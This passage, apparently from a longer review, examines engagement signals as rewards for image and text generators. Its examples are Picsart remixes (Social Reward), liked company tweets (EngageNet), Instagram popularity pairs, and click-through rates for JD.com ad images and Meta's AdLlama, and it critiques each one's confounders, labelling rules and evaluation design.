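Suppose people remixed 1,000 of these images, and 990 of them got their first remix within 800 views. The threshold is then 800. An image with 900 views and no remixes counts as unpopular, because nearly all the remixed images got their first remix in fewer views. An image with 300 views and no remixes is excluded from the data.

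Both images have the same prompt, so the model compares one crown with another rather than a crown with a dragon. All the images appeared under a single public Picsart profile, so the prompt writers' followings could not affect the result. This removes the confounder that made the nail-art forum on Reddit hard to interpret.

Isajanyan and colleagues compare these precautions with those in *Intrinsic Image Popularity Assessment* (2019), which built pairs of Instagram images to reduce the influence of non-visual factors. That study's model slightly outperformed people at judging which images were popular. The Picsart team had the advantage of knowing how many views an image had before anyone reused it.

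The final dataset has about 1.7 million images from 104,000 prompts, and 8% of the images are popular. Each prompt supplies about 29 pairs on average, and many of those pairs share an image, so the 3 million pairs contain much less independent information than 3 million unrelated pairs would.

### What people reuse

Remixing was spread fairly widely across users. The most active 10% made about 40% of the remixes, and the least active half made about 30%.

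The researchers grouped the prompts in their dataset by meaning and compared them with the prompts in two preference datasets, ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic. Background photos, flowers, fashion, and interior and exterior design were much more common among the Picsart prompts, as one would expect from people who need material for a collage or a poster. The Picsart dataset includes only prompts that produced at least one popular image, so it shows what succeeds on Picsart better than what its members ask for.

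Two existing measures poorly predicted which images people remixed. An aesthetic score from LAION, an organization that publishes open image datasets, picked the popular image in 55.3% of pairs. A measure of how well the image matched the prompt did so in 51.9%, barely better than guessing. Reuse therefore depends on something these two measures miss, possibly something other than general beauty or how well the image matches the prompt.

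### Training the reward model

The prompt-matching measure uses CLIP, a model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Its original training moved the vectors of matching images and texts closer together. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Social Reward is a version of CLIP with further training on the Picsart triplets. It still compares a prompt's vector with an image's vector, but the similarity now serves as a prediction of how popular the image will be. The researchers changed only the last few layers of the model and trained them with a triplet loss:

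loss = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + α)

Here a is the prompt's vector, p is the popular image's, n is the unpopular image's, and α is a margin. The double bars denote the distance between two vectors. If the margin is 0.2 and the squared distances from the prompt are 1.4 for the popular image and 1.5 for the unpopular one, the popular image is already closer, but the loss is still 0.1. Training continues to pull the popular image closer until its squared distance falls to 1.3, when the loss reaches zero and the pair stops affecting the model. The hinge loss that Hessel and colleagues used for Reddit posts works the same way.

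The researchers tested the model on pairs from prompts they had kept out of training. The table compares the model with three reward models trained on choices or ratings that people gave on request.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy on Picsart pairs |
|---|---|
| Social Reward | 69.7% |
| PickScore | 62.6% |
| ImageReward | 60.5% |
| HPS v2 | 59.4% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 55.3% |
| CLIP without further training | 51.9% |

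The rise from 51.9% to 69.7% is good evidence that remix data contain a pattern a model can learn and apply to new prompts. It is harder to establish whether that pattern is the community's taste.

### Extreme pairs and a shared labelling rule

Most of the popular images are presumably among the most remixed on the site, while the unpopular ones had no remixes. The test leaves out images in between, so it does not show whether Social Reward can distinguish an image with 50 remixes from one with 5. A developer who uses the model to pick the best of twenty outputs needs it to make such finer distinctions, because most of the twenty will fall between the two extremes.

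Given such extreme pairs, 69.7% is modest. In *GuessTheKarma*, the players' majority choice matched the Reddit scores in nearly 90% of similarly extreme pairs. The Picsart task is harder in one way, because both images come from the same prompt. Still, either CLIP fails to capture much of what makes an image worth remixing, or many of the labels reflect luck and exposure.

Social Reward also had the advantage of training on pairs built by the same rule as the test pairs, while its rivals were not trained on Picsart data. If that rule makes systematic errors, a model that learns them scores higher on the test. For example, if Picsart's search tends to show bright images first, bright images will more often be popular in both sets, and a model that favors brightness will score higher without being a better judge of quality.

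Without any Picsart training, PickScore achieved nearly two thirds of Social Reward's advantage over guessing, so people's preferences when remixing overlap a good deal with their choices when asked. The paper does not report how well Social Reward predicts the choices in PickScore's test set, or how PickScore would do after further training on remixes. The second result would help separate the value of the data from the benefit of training on Picsart.

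The choice of loss function also accounts for some of the lead. Accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 69.7% across the five tested. The researchers seem to have compared them on the test pairs, since the best figure matches the final result, but the test set is large enough that the resulting bias is probably small.

The single public profile hides who made an image, but the influencer rule makes the label depend on who reused it. One remix by an influencer is enough for an image to be labeled popular, even if nobody else reused it. Isajanyan and colleagues describe each example as a collective vote by the community, which doesn't fit an image that only one person reused. An influencer's edit may also draw many followers to the original image. Isajanyan and colleagues do not report how many popular images qualified only through this rule, or how accuracy changes without them.

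The generator that made each image is another possible confounder. If Picsart replaced one generator with another during the ten months, images from the older one had longer to collect remixes. Social Reward could then learn to recognize the older generator's style. The researchers matched prompts but do not report matching generators.

### Asking creators what would become popular

The researchers also ran a user study with 100 prompts from PickScore's test set. For each prompt, they generated 20 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available text-to-image model, and selected the image that Social Reward scored highest and the one that PickScore scored highest. They then asked popular Picsart creators which of the two images was more likely to become popular on the platform. The creators chose Social Reward's image 52% of the time and PickScore's 31% of the time, and called the rest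 ties.

If each prompt received one verdict, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This is useful evidence because the prompts came from outside Picsart and the verdicts didn't depend on the labelling rule. But the creators were predicting popularity, so they may not have chosen the image they liked better. People are not very good at such predictions, as the players of *GuessTheKarma* showed. Successful creators probably know their site better than those players knew Reddit, though some may be among the influencers whose remixes helped to create the labels.

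A more direct test would be to post both images under the same profile, show them to randomly chosen users and count remixes per view.

### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

To improve an image generator, Isajanyan and colleagues scored a million images that Picsart members had generated. For each prompt, they selected the highest- and lowest-scoring images and added a special tag to the lowest-scoring one. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the selected images and an equal number from a public LAION dataset, about 330,000 in total. The LAION images were used for regularization, to keep the model from drifting too far from what it had already learned.

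The tag is a conditioning label. When someone requests an image, the tag serves as a negative prompt, steering the generator away from what it has learned to associate with the tag. Unlike the reinforcement learning in *ViCo*, this method does not repeatedly generate new images and push their scores higher, so the generator has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The researchers compared the original and fine-tuned models on general prompts from a public collection, making four images per prompt with each model:

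| Measure | Original average | Fine-tuned average | Share of comparisons won by the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Reward | −0.095 | −0.062 | 75.6% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.902 | 6.011 | 71.2% |
| HPS v2 | 0.259 | 0.261 | 71.4% |
| ImageReward | 0.117 | 0.288 | 70.6% |
| PickScore | 0.199 | 0.201 | 67.8% |
| CLIP prompt alignment | 0.280 | 0.278 | 43.8% |

The rise in Social Reward is weak evidence, because the same model was used to select the training images. The gains on ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore are more convincing, since those models were trained on people's judgements, not remixes. But no human raters compared the two generators' images, and nobody posted the images on Picsart to see whether members would remix them more.

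It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the remix data. The original model had no extra training, so it is not a fair control. Picsart's own generators made half of the new training images, and if those generators were better than Stable Diffusion 2.1, training on their output could have raised every quality score. Training another copy on the same images with randomly assigned tags would have isolated the effect of Social Reward.

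Prompt alignment, as measured by CLIP, fell on both sets of prompts. On Picsart's own prompts, the average dropped slightly, from 0.260 to 0.256, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the original in only 43% of comparisons.

Isajanyan and colleagues suggest that users may accept a worse match with the prompt for an image that is easier to edit. Their test data offer only limited support for this. If people regularly made this tradeoff, popular images should match their prompts worse than unpopular ones, and CLIP would pick the popular image less than half the time. It picked the popular image 51.9% of the time. A simpler explanation is that alignment hardly affects remixing, because someone browsing for a floral frame doesn't care whether the original prompt asked for roses or peonies. Training on the reward would then do little to preserve alignment, even though it matters to the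 person who wrote the prompt.

### Zero remixes after how many views?

According to the paper's main text, unpopular images had "relatively close exposure time" to popular ones. But the procedure in the appendix sets only a minimum number of views for the unpopular images, so the popular image in a pair could have had far more views.

Suppose a popular image got 250 remixes from 500,000 views, a rate of 0.05%. An equally appealing image with 800 views would get 0.4 remixes on average and have a 67% chance (e^−0.4) of getting none. If it got none, the rule would label it unpopular only because fewer people had seen it.

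The threshold is probably also too low, because the researchers calculated it only from images that people remixed. Images that would need 5,000 views to get a first remix often never reach 5,000 views, so they are underrepresented in the calculation. The same threshold also seems to apply to every prompt, although people probably remix frames and backgrounds at a much higher rate than portraits.

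Cumulative advantage from earlier remixes cannot distort a count of views before the first remix, because the image has no remixes yet that could attract more. It can still distort the number of remixes that a popular image ends up with.

An alternative is to compare remixes per view. The image with 250 remixes from 500,000 views (0.05%) would then rank below one with 3 remixes from 1,000 views (0.3%). But the second image could easily have received 1 or 6 remixes by chance, so comparing rates also requires a minimum number of views or a margin of error.

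### Inverse-propensity weighting

Remixes per view also depend on who sees an image. On Picsart, someone who searches for frames is more likely both to see a frame and to remix it.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each reaction by the probability that the person would see the item, which is called the propensity. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, took the method from causal inference and applied it to clicks on search results. For one image and N users, it gives

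estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (Yᵤ / θᵤ)

where Yᵤ is 1 if user u reacted and 0 otherwise, and θᵤ is the probability that user u saw the image. If a user would react with probability γ after seeing it, the chance of a recorded reaction is θ × γ. Dividing by θ leaves γ on average.

Take a floral frame on a site with 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 often search for frames:

| Users | Probability of seeing the frame | Viewers | Remixes | Weight of each remix | Weighted remixes |
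|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who search for frames | 0.8 | 800 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| 9,000 others | 0.1 | 900 | 9 | 10 | 90 |

The simple rate is 49 remixes from 1,700 views, or 2.9%. The weighted estimate is 140 remixes from 10,000 users, or 1.4%, which is the expected rate if every user had seen the frame. The simple rate is about twice as high because frame enthusiasts make up nearly half of the viewers but only a tenth of the users.

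Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, use the same idea to train recommendation systems. They stress that the absence of a click is not a rejection, because the user may never have seen the item. For each user and item, their loss is

(Y / θ) × L₁ + (1 − Y / θ) × L₀

where L₁ is the loss if the user is interested in the item and L₀ is the loss if not. A remix from someone with a 0.1 chance of seeing the frame counts as 10 × L₁ − 9 × L₀. On average, for every such person there are nine others who would have remixed the frame but never saw it, and the formula first treats those nine as uninterested. Subtracting 9 × L₀ cancels that mistake. No view threshold is necessary, because the weights on the reactions make up for the people who never saw the item.

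This weighting makes the estimate noisier. In the example, each remix from the 9,000 other users counts ten times, so if there had by chance been 5 such remixes instead of 9, the estimate would have fallen from 1.4% to 1.0%. Saito and colleagues limit this noise by clipping, which replaces any propensity below a chosen minimum with that minimum. With a minimum of 0.2, those remixes would count only five times each. The estimate would vary less, but it would average 0.95%, which is too low.

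The method also depends on knowing the propensities. Joachims and colleagues require that every item a user would want has some chance of being seen, and that the propensities depend only on recorded information. Weighting cannot correct for an image that Picsart never showed to anyone. Joachims and colleagues estimated how much position matters by running a small experiment that moved randomly chosen results to the top of the page. Saito and colleagues instead estimated propensities in their real-world test from each item's existing popularity. That would be risky on Picsart, because an image that people remix often because it is good would appear to have been shown more than it was, and its remixes would count for less.

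Propensities are hard to estimate from logs alone when a platform always puts its best images first. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) explains that separating the effects of position and relevance usually requires seeing the same item in two positions for the same search. Stoddard's repeated snapshots also relied on items changing position.

Results on real data are mixed. Joachims and colleagues report a substantial improvement on a working search engine, and Saito and colleagues found better song recommendations on almost every measure. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several correction methods, including inverse-propensity weighting, on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Position clearly affected clicks, and the corrections reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts.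 The corrections did not necessarily fail, because experts may value different things from users, but better click predictions are not enough to show that a model has learned what is relevant.

Picsart's threshold avoids estimating propensities, but it discards most images and leaves the popular ones uncorrected. A reasonable compromise would be to compare remixes per view within the same kind of placement, such as search results for the same words, and to check the comparison by showing a small random sample of images in each placement.

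### Later work

Other researchers have cited Social Reward, but no one seems to have replicated it independently. *CAP* (Aghazadeh and Kovashka, 2024) mentions it among methods based on human feedback, but tests its own measure for advertising images against ImageReward and two other metrics. *GuessBench* (2025) also cites it. Repeating the labelling would require Picsart's view logs or similar records from another platform.

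Recent work on image generators has used votes from people asked to compare images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses PickScore and a new reward model trained on about 5 million votes collected through the Arena leaderboard between April 2025 and June 2026. The votes cover images from more than 100 generators. They outnumber Picsart's 3 million pairs, so reuse data no longer have the clear advantage in scale they had in 2024.

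The 2026 system also has a separate score for whether an image contains what the prompt requested, because its preference rewards do not explicitly measure this. Another component penalizes known ways of raising the reward without improving the image. A generator trained on remixes would probably need the same additions, because prompt alignment matters little to people who remix images.

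## Likes on company tweets as a reward and a ranking of image generators

Likes on a social network depend partly on who posts and who follows them, unlike remixes of images under Picsart's single public profile. To account for this, Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, compared each company's tweets only with that company's other tweets. They used the resulting labels to train a model that predicts likes, to tune an image generator and to rank other generators.

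### Likes relative to the account's own record

The researchers collected 168 million tweets from 10,135 company accounts, dating from 2007 to January 2023. They chose companies because companies post to get reactions, and their posts are cleaner than those of private users.

A raw count of likes mostly reflects how many followers an account has. Khurana and colleagues therefore ranked each account's tweets by likes and labeled the top 10% high, the next 30% medium and the other 60% low. They also scaled likes within each account to a score from 0 to 100. The score seems to work roughly like a percentile, so a tweet with more likes than 90% of its account's tweets would score about 90.

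A tweet also needed more than 40 likes to enter the high group, 30 to enter the medium group and 20 to enter the low group. The final dataset, EngagingImageNet, has 144,905 high, 336,200 medium and 356,427 low examples. Without these minimums, the low group should be about six times as large as the high group, but it is only about two and a half times as large. The minimums therefore probably removed more than half of the low group, mostly tweets from accounts that get few likes.

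This partly undoes the correction for the author. If a small company's typical tweet gets 15 likes, its tweets that remain in the data all come from the half with more likes and have high scores. A model can then predict a high score from the company's name alone.

Scaling likes within an account also doesn't correct for changes over time. If a company doubles its following between 2018 and 2022, its later tweets will score higher regardless of what they show. Prize draws and paid promotion can also raise the likes on a dull picture. Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for outside events or trending topics.

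### The size of the dataset

Khurana and colleagues give several sizes for the dataset. They cite 28.5 million tweets with images, videos or animations when comparing it with collections of paid judgements. They then report 837,532 samples in the main text, while an appendix describes filters that left 365,129 tweets from 592 accounts over five years.

The last two figures are compatible if a sample is one image, since a tweet can carry up to four; the average would be about 2.3 images per tweet. According to the appendix, every image in a tweet received equal credit for the tweet's likes, which supports this reading, but the paper does not reconcile the numbers. On this reading, the model learned from 592 companies, far fewer than the 10,135 in the original collection.

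The researchers picked about 2,000 test samples at random from each group. If they split the data by image rather than by tweet, some test images may come from the same tweet as a training image and have the same score.

### Predicting likes with EngageNet

Khurana and colleagues built EngageNet by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, to predict the score. EngageNet receives the image, its size and main colours, a short description with tags, the company's name and the posting date. It outputs a number from 0 to 100.

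Language models normally learn by predicting the next piece of text, so a wrong number counts as just another wrong word. If the right answer is 60, this training doesn't inherently penalize a guess of 20 more than a guess of 59. The researchers therefore added a small network that outputs the score directly, and penalized it by the square of its error, which is 1 for a guess of 59 and 1,600 for a guess of 20.

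They also made artificial bad examples by pairing a quarter of the high and medium tweets with unrelated images and scoring these pairs between 5 and 15. This hardly changed prediction accuracy, but without such examples, a reward model might give an image generator a high score for an attractive picture of the wrong thing.

The researchers measured accuracy by the straight-line correlation between predicted and actual scores:

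| Version of EngageNet | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.62 |
| Without the date | 0.54 |
| Without the company | 0.52 |
| Without the date or company | 0.45 |
| Full model trained on random scores | 0.06 |

Existing preference models, such as PickScore, had correlations below 0.08. Based on squared correlations, a linear prediction from the full model accounts for about 39% of the variation in scores. Without company or date, the model accounts for about 20%, roughly half as much, so content still predicts likes to some extent.

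A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to choosing the more popular of two random images about 65% of the time, under the usual bell-curve assumptions. This is close to the accuracy Hessel and colleagues achieved with images on Reddit. The full model's correlation of 0.62 corresponds to about 71%.

The 0.45 cannot be attributed to content alone, because a picture may contain a Gucci logo or a Christmas tree, which reveals some of the company and date information that the researchers tried to withhold. A company's name can also help a model interpret a picture, because Airbnb's and Lenovo's followers like different things. A model given only the company and date would have helped separate these effects, but Khurana and colleagues did not report one.

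The published prompt also leaves out the tweet's text. If a company writes "Like this post to win a handbag" above a photograph of the handbag, EngageNet can only attribute the likes to the photograph and its description.

Some of what EngageNet learned seems to apply beyond company tweets. Khurana and colleagues trained it further on 15,000 Flickr images to predict favourites per view, which corrects for exposure. Its predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.53, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary LLaVA model given the same extra training. The Flickr photographs came from individual users, so the gain cannot come from recognizing the companies.

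### Better prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Khurana and colleagues then tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, produce images that people would like more.

The simplest method changes only the prompt. The researchers took the caption of a low-scoring tweet, found the most similar caption among the high-scoring training images and, if it was similar enough, used it as the prompt instead. In their example, both captions describe a living room with a couch, a coffee table and a rug, but only the one from the high-scoring image mentions large windows.

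The second method fine-tunes the generator on well-liked images, those in the high group. The generator learns to remove noise from them, as in its usual training. Other developers have used a similar approach to teach Stable Diffusion to imitate anime or Pokémon.

The third method, reinforcement learning, had two versions. One used EngageNet's predicted likes as the reward. The other rewarded images whose colours and objects matched those a separate model predicted for a popular image.

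The table shows predicted scores for images made from the captions of high-, medium- and low-scoring tweets. The last column is the LAION aesthetic score for the images in the high group.

| Generator | High | Medium | Low | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 56.1 | 51.7 | 38.8 | 5.20 |
| Fine-tuned on well-liked images | 62.0 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 4.81 |
| Reinforcement learning, predicted likes | 58.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 | 5.18 |
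| Reinforcement learning, colours and objects | 57.9 | 53.0 | 39.5 | 5.25 |

Fine-tuning raised the predicted scores by 9–11%, and reinforcement learning raised them by 2–4%. The researchers tested better prompts only on the low group, where the prompts raised the original generator's score by 13%, from 38.8 to 43.8. Combining better prompts with fine-tuning raised the score to 46.6.

Khurana and colleagues report an average gain of 12.4% from better prompts. That average includes a 38% gain for real images, where using a better prompt presumably meant replacing an unpopular photograph with a popular one. Without real images, the average gain across the 13 generators is about 10.5%. The gain also comes from changing what the picture shows, and a hotel whose rooms have small windows can't use an image with large ones, even if it would get more likes.

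Using a newer generator helped more than any of these methods. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 50.7 on the low group with the original prompts and no training on likes.

The researchers also fine-tuned SDXL, a larger generator, at a reduced resolution of 512 pixels. Its score for the high group rose from 48.9 to 73.9, but much of this gain seems to have made up for damage caused by lowering the resolution. On the low group, fine-tuning raised the reduced-resolution SDXL's score from 35.1 to 48.3, slightly below the 49.1 that SDXL scored without any fine-tuning in the experiment on prompts.

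### Side effects of the training

Fine-tuning lowered the aesthetic score in all three groups to below the real images' average of about 5.1. The generator may have learned to make pictures that people like in company tweets but that are less beautiful, or it may have learned to imitate ordinary marketing pictures, including their flaws. The aesthetic score is a prediction, and no human raters compared the pictures before and after training.

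The fine-tuned model's images also looked more like advertisements. Khurana and colleagues show melted chocolate with a dramatic splash, sneakers in a fashionable street photograph and a golden retriever in a Christmas scene. They say the model uses persuasion strategies such as social appeal and social identity more than the original generator did. This style is unsurprising for a model trained on marketing, but someone asking for a plain picture of a shoe may not want it. Whether training on engagement can also make a model manipulate people is a separate question.

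The ranking of the methods depends on the reward. Fine-tuning on popular images was the best of the three kinds of training when scored by predicted likes, but it lowered the average reward for colours and objects from 242.5 to 239.0 for the high group and from 238.5 to 223.6 for the low group. Both rewards come from the same likes, so a reward derived from real engagement does not necessarily measure engagement well.

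### Elo ratings in the Engagement Arena

The Engagement Arena ranks image generators by comparing images they make from the same prompts. A version of EngageNet scores the images, and the higher-scoring image in each pair wins.

The wins determine each generator's Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that one player beats the other:

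P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. In the usual version, a player gains points after a win and loses them after a defeat, and an unexpected result changes the ratings more. The margin of victory doesn't matter, so an image's win by 60 to 59 counts as much as a win by 60 to 20.

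| Images | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Real images from the tweets | 1070 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1041 |
| Flux.1-dev | 1024 |
| SDXL | 1011 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned on well-liked images | 967 |
| DALL·E 2 | 946 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, reinforcement learning on predicted likes | 940 |
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 929 |

The fine-tuned generator's lead of 38 points over the original means it should win about 55% of their comparisons. After reinforcement learning on predicted likes, the generator leads the original by only 11 points and should win about 52%. Generators have changed a great deal since these models came out, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

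### A judge trained on the test data

The version of EngageNet used to judge the arena was trained on all of EngagingImageNet, including the test set. Khurana and colleagues cite its correlation of 0.87 with actual likes as evidence that it is effective, but they measured this on tweets whose scores were in its training data. The ordinary version reached only 0.62 on tweets outside its training data, so much of the difference is probably memorization. The lower figure is the better guide to how the judge would perform on new tweets.

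For generated images, even 0.62 may be too optimistic, because EngageNet was trained on pictures that companies chose to post, and its training data included no generated images with real likes. It could systematically overrate glossy generated pictures, and nothing in the arena would reveal the mistake.

Training the judge on the test set also favours the real images, because their actual scores were in its training data. In the high group they averaged 91, compared with 56 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, though real photographs may well be better anyway.

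The same judge grades the tuned generators, which makes the evaluation circular because the training images, the reward for reinforcement learning and the judge all came from likes in one dataset. If people liked a company's red pictures because the pictures announced sales, reinforcement learning could make the generator's images redder, and a judge trained on the same tweets would score them higher.

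Khurana and colleagues did not post any of the generated images to count their likes, so all of the gains in this study are in predicted likes. Using a judge trained on different accounts and a later period would have been an easier way to improve the evaluation, but it would still only have predicted likes.

### The question put to human raters

Khurana and colleagues also compared EngageNet's rankings with people's choices. Each participant saw 60 pairs of images, drawn from a pool of 200, and chose the image in each pair that they found more visually appealing and engaging. The two images came from different generators given the same description. The participants' choices matched EngageNet's ranking 64.4% of the time.

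This is better than chance, but the question was about the participants' own taste. They were not asked to predict likes, and they did not see the images in a feed of tweets from companies they followed. *GuessTheKarma* showed that what people like can differ from what they expect to be popular.

The images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Sigma and DALL·E 2, which Khurana and colleagues chose because their Elo ratings were far apart. EngageNet's scores could match people's preferences simply because images from better generators do better on both. None of the three generators was trained on likes, so the study also doesn't test whether people prefer a generator's images after it has been tuned on likes.

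### Pairs from the same Instagram account

Scaling likes within an account is a looser control than directly comparing two posts from that account. Keyan Ding, Kede Ma and Shiqi Wang made such comparisons for *Intrinsic Image Popularity Assessment*, using more than 200 million Instagram posts. Both images in a pair came from the same account and went up within ten days of each other. They had the same hashtags and mentions of other users, and their captions contained at most six other words. Each image had to be at least a month old, so that its likes had stopped growing.

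To decide how large a gap in likes a pair needed, the researchers treated each post's result as one noisy draw. If an image could go up many times, the logarithm of its likes would vary around a stable average with standard deviation σ. The probability that image A really has the higher average is then

P(A is more popular) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (√2 σ))

where S_A and S_B are the logarithms of the two counts and Φ gives the area to the left of a point under the standard bell curve. Ding, Ma and Wang set σ to 0.3 and required a probability of at least 95%. With natural logarithms, this means that the winner needed about twice as many likes, the same ratio that Hessel and colleagues used on Reddit. However, the 95% depends on the assumed σ, which the researchers chose without posting the same image repeatedly.

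This produced 2.5 million pairs. One model was trained to predict the number of likes from the image, follower counts and other context. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual likes on new posts, much higher than EngageNet's 0.62, but it identified the more popular image in only 66.5% of same-account pairs. A network of the same type trained directly on pairs reached 76.7%. Ding, Ma and Wang suggest that strong clues such as follower counts dominated the first model's training, so it learned less from the image.

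EngageNet could have the same weakness with company names and dates. Khurana and colleagues collected pairs of similar images that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other, but they used them as illustrations and to look for patterns in what each brand's followers liked. They did not report how often EngageNet picked the image with more likes.

The Instagram model was also robust to random errors. When the researchers reversed 30% of its training labels, accuracy on the test pairs fell only to 73.1%. This supports the view that luck does less damage than confounders, at least with millions of pairs.

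Thirty students judged 1,000 of the same pairs. They were right 66.6% of the time individually and 72.4% of the time by majority vote. The students had not followed these accounts, which sometimes affected their accuracy. In one pair, most of them chose a picture of food over one of a house, but the house had received more likes. The account had posted so many pictures of food that its followers may have grown tired of them.

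The model learned a narrow set of preferences. It gave its highest scores to pictures of beautiful people, followed by selfies and spectacular scenery, and its lowest to empty backgrounds. It was right on 58.9% of the pairs from r/pics. Comparing posts from the same account removes the advantage of a large following, but the labels still reflect what Instagram users reward.

### Clicks on product images

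Advertisers can show new images to real users and count the reactions, which Khurana and colleagues did not do. In *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese retailer JD.com, trained a system to design backgrounds for product pictures. Their reward was the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, which let them correct for exposure directly.

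Each training pair consisted of two advertising images for the same product, usually with different backgrounds, so the model could not simply learn that some products get more clicks than others. The reward model picked the image with the higher click rate in 58.6% of the company's test pairs, while general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as guessing.

The labels are noisy. A test image needed at least 1,000 views, and the two click rates had to differ by at least 5% in relative terms. At a click rate of 3%, that minimum gap is only 0.15 percentage points, while the standard error of the difference between two images with 1,000 views each is about 0.76 points. Many test pairs probably had more views and larger gaps, but some labels must have been due to chance, so even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%. Training images needed only 50 views, which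 at the same rate means one or two clicks each.

A multimodal model writes a description of a background, and Stable Diffusion generates that background around the original picture of the product. The reward model compares two such images, and the description used for the preferred one becomes a positive example for direct preference optimization.

The training led to clear overoptimization. Advertising professionals judged that product and background matched in 84.2% of images before training, but in only 59.7% after five rounds of training on predicted clicks. A lively sports background might suit running shoes, for example, but the model could learn to put it behind cosmetics too.

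Chen and colleagues reduced this problem with a second kind of comparison. They kept a successful background description fixed and changed the product, either by hiding 75% of its picture or by substituting text about another product. An extra loss trained the model to give the description a higher probability with the right product than with the altered one. This loss does not reward a background that fits every product equally well. With it, 79.8% of images still matched after five rounds.

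The researchers then ran a one-week test on a large shopping platform, with more than 10 million views across 44 product categories. Images from the full system had a 7.4% higher click rate than images from the model before click training. Training on predicted clicks without the extra loss gave a 5.7% gain.

This is much stronger evidence than a predicted score, but professionals made sure that only images with matching backgrounds went online. Users therefore never saw the worst results of overoptimization, so the test did not measure whether those images would have attracted clicks or put people off.

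The platform also used a multi-armed bandit, an adaptive algorithm like the one in the caption contest, to choose which images to show. Each image-generation method supplied two images per product, so a method that made two very different images could have gained from the bandit's choice between them, even if its average image was no better. In a separate A/B test with more than 60 million views, adding the generated images raised the click rate by 2%.

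### Clicks on advertising text

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to text at Meta. Their model, AdLlama, suggests new versions of an advertiser's text.

The training data came from advertisers who had tried several texts in the same advertisement. The picture, title and targeting criteria stayed the same, and the text with the higher click rate counted as the preferred one. These texts are more closely matched than a company's tweets, although Meta's delivery system may still have shown them to different people.

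The researchers found that a reward model trained on pairs ordered similar texts better than one trained to predict click rates directly, which fits the Instagram result. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write texts that were too long.

The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertising text. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the test gives good evidence of some improvement but an imprecise estimate of its size.

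The difference also reflects the whole effect of offering advertisers a tool, not just the effect of better wording. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them. Those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their texts, and Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from giving the system more to choose from.

Advertisers usually want sales, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a substitute because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. A text that promises more than the product delivers could get more clicks but fewer purchases, and they report no purchase figures for the test.

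AdLlama learned from past advertisements in a single round of training. Its developers suggest feeding the results of its own texts back into training so that it can adapt to new trends. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) offers related evidence from a chat model trained in repeated rounds while in live use. In one A/B test, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic raised a measure of engagement depth by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from earlier versions. In a seven-day test, adding image generation on request raised a measure of engagement breadth by 1.7% over text alone. The next version, which could also add images without a request, gained another 2.1%, though it included other improvements.

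## Likes and scores as prediction targets and quality tags

ViCo, AdLlama and the tuned versions of Stable Diffusion learned to produce outputs that a model of engagement scored highly. Developers can also use engagement data without rewarding a model for getting more likes. A model can learn to predict how many likes a picture got, or an image generator can train on captions that include a label for how well each picture scored.

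Singh and colleagues trained their vision-language model, Behavior-LLaVA, to predict people's reactions to Reddit and YouTube posts, expecting it to learn about the posts' content in the process.

### Selecting posts and comments

The Reddit data came from r/pics and r/videos. Singh and colleagues kept posts from January 2018 to January 2022, by which time r/pics had banned images with text added on top. This left 1.4 million images and 1.1 million videos. They removed adult content, duplicates and posts by bots, then dropped very short or near-duplicate comments. They also removed posts left with fewer than two comments, which cut the remaining images by 28% and videos by 60%. After further losses, partly because about half of the linked YouTube videos had disappeared, 400,000 images and 80,000 videos remained.

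Another 250,000 videos came directly from YouTube, from well-known channels listed in the database Wikidata. Each video needed more than 10,000 views, and the researchers excluded categories such as music, gaming, anime, memes and news. They kept the most-liked comments, about three per video.

The data therefore lacks most posts that nobody noticed, including good ones that were unlucky. The filters also removed most jokes that depend on text over a picture, so Behavior-LLaVA learned little from the kind of humor that makes memes popular.

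### Training with and without reactions

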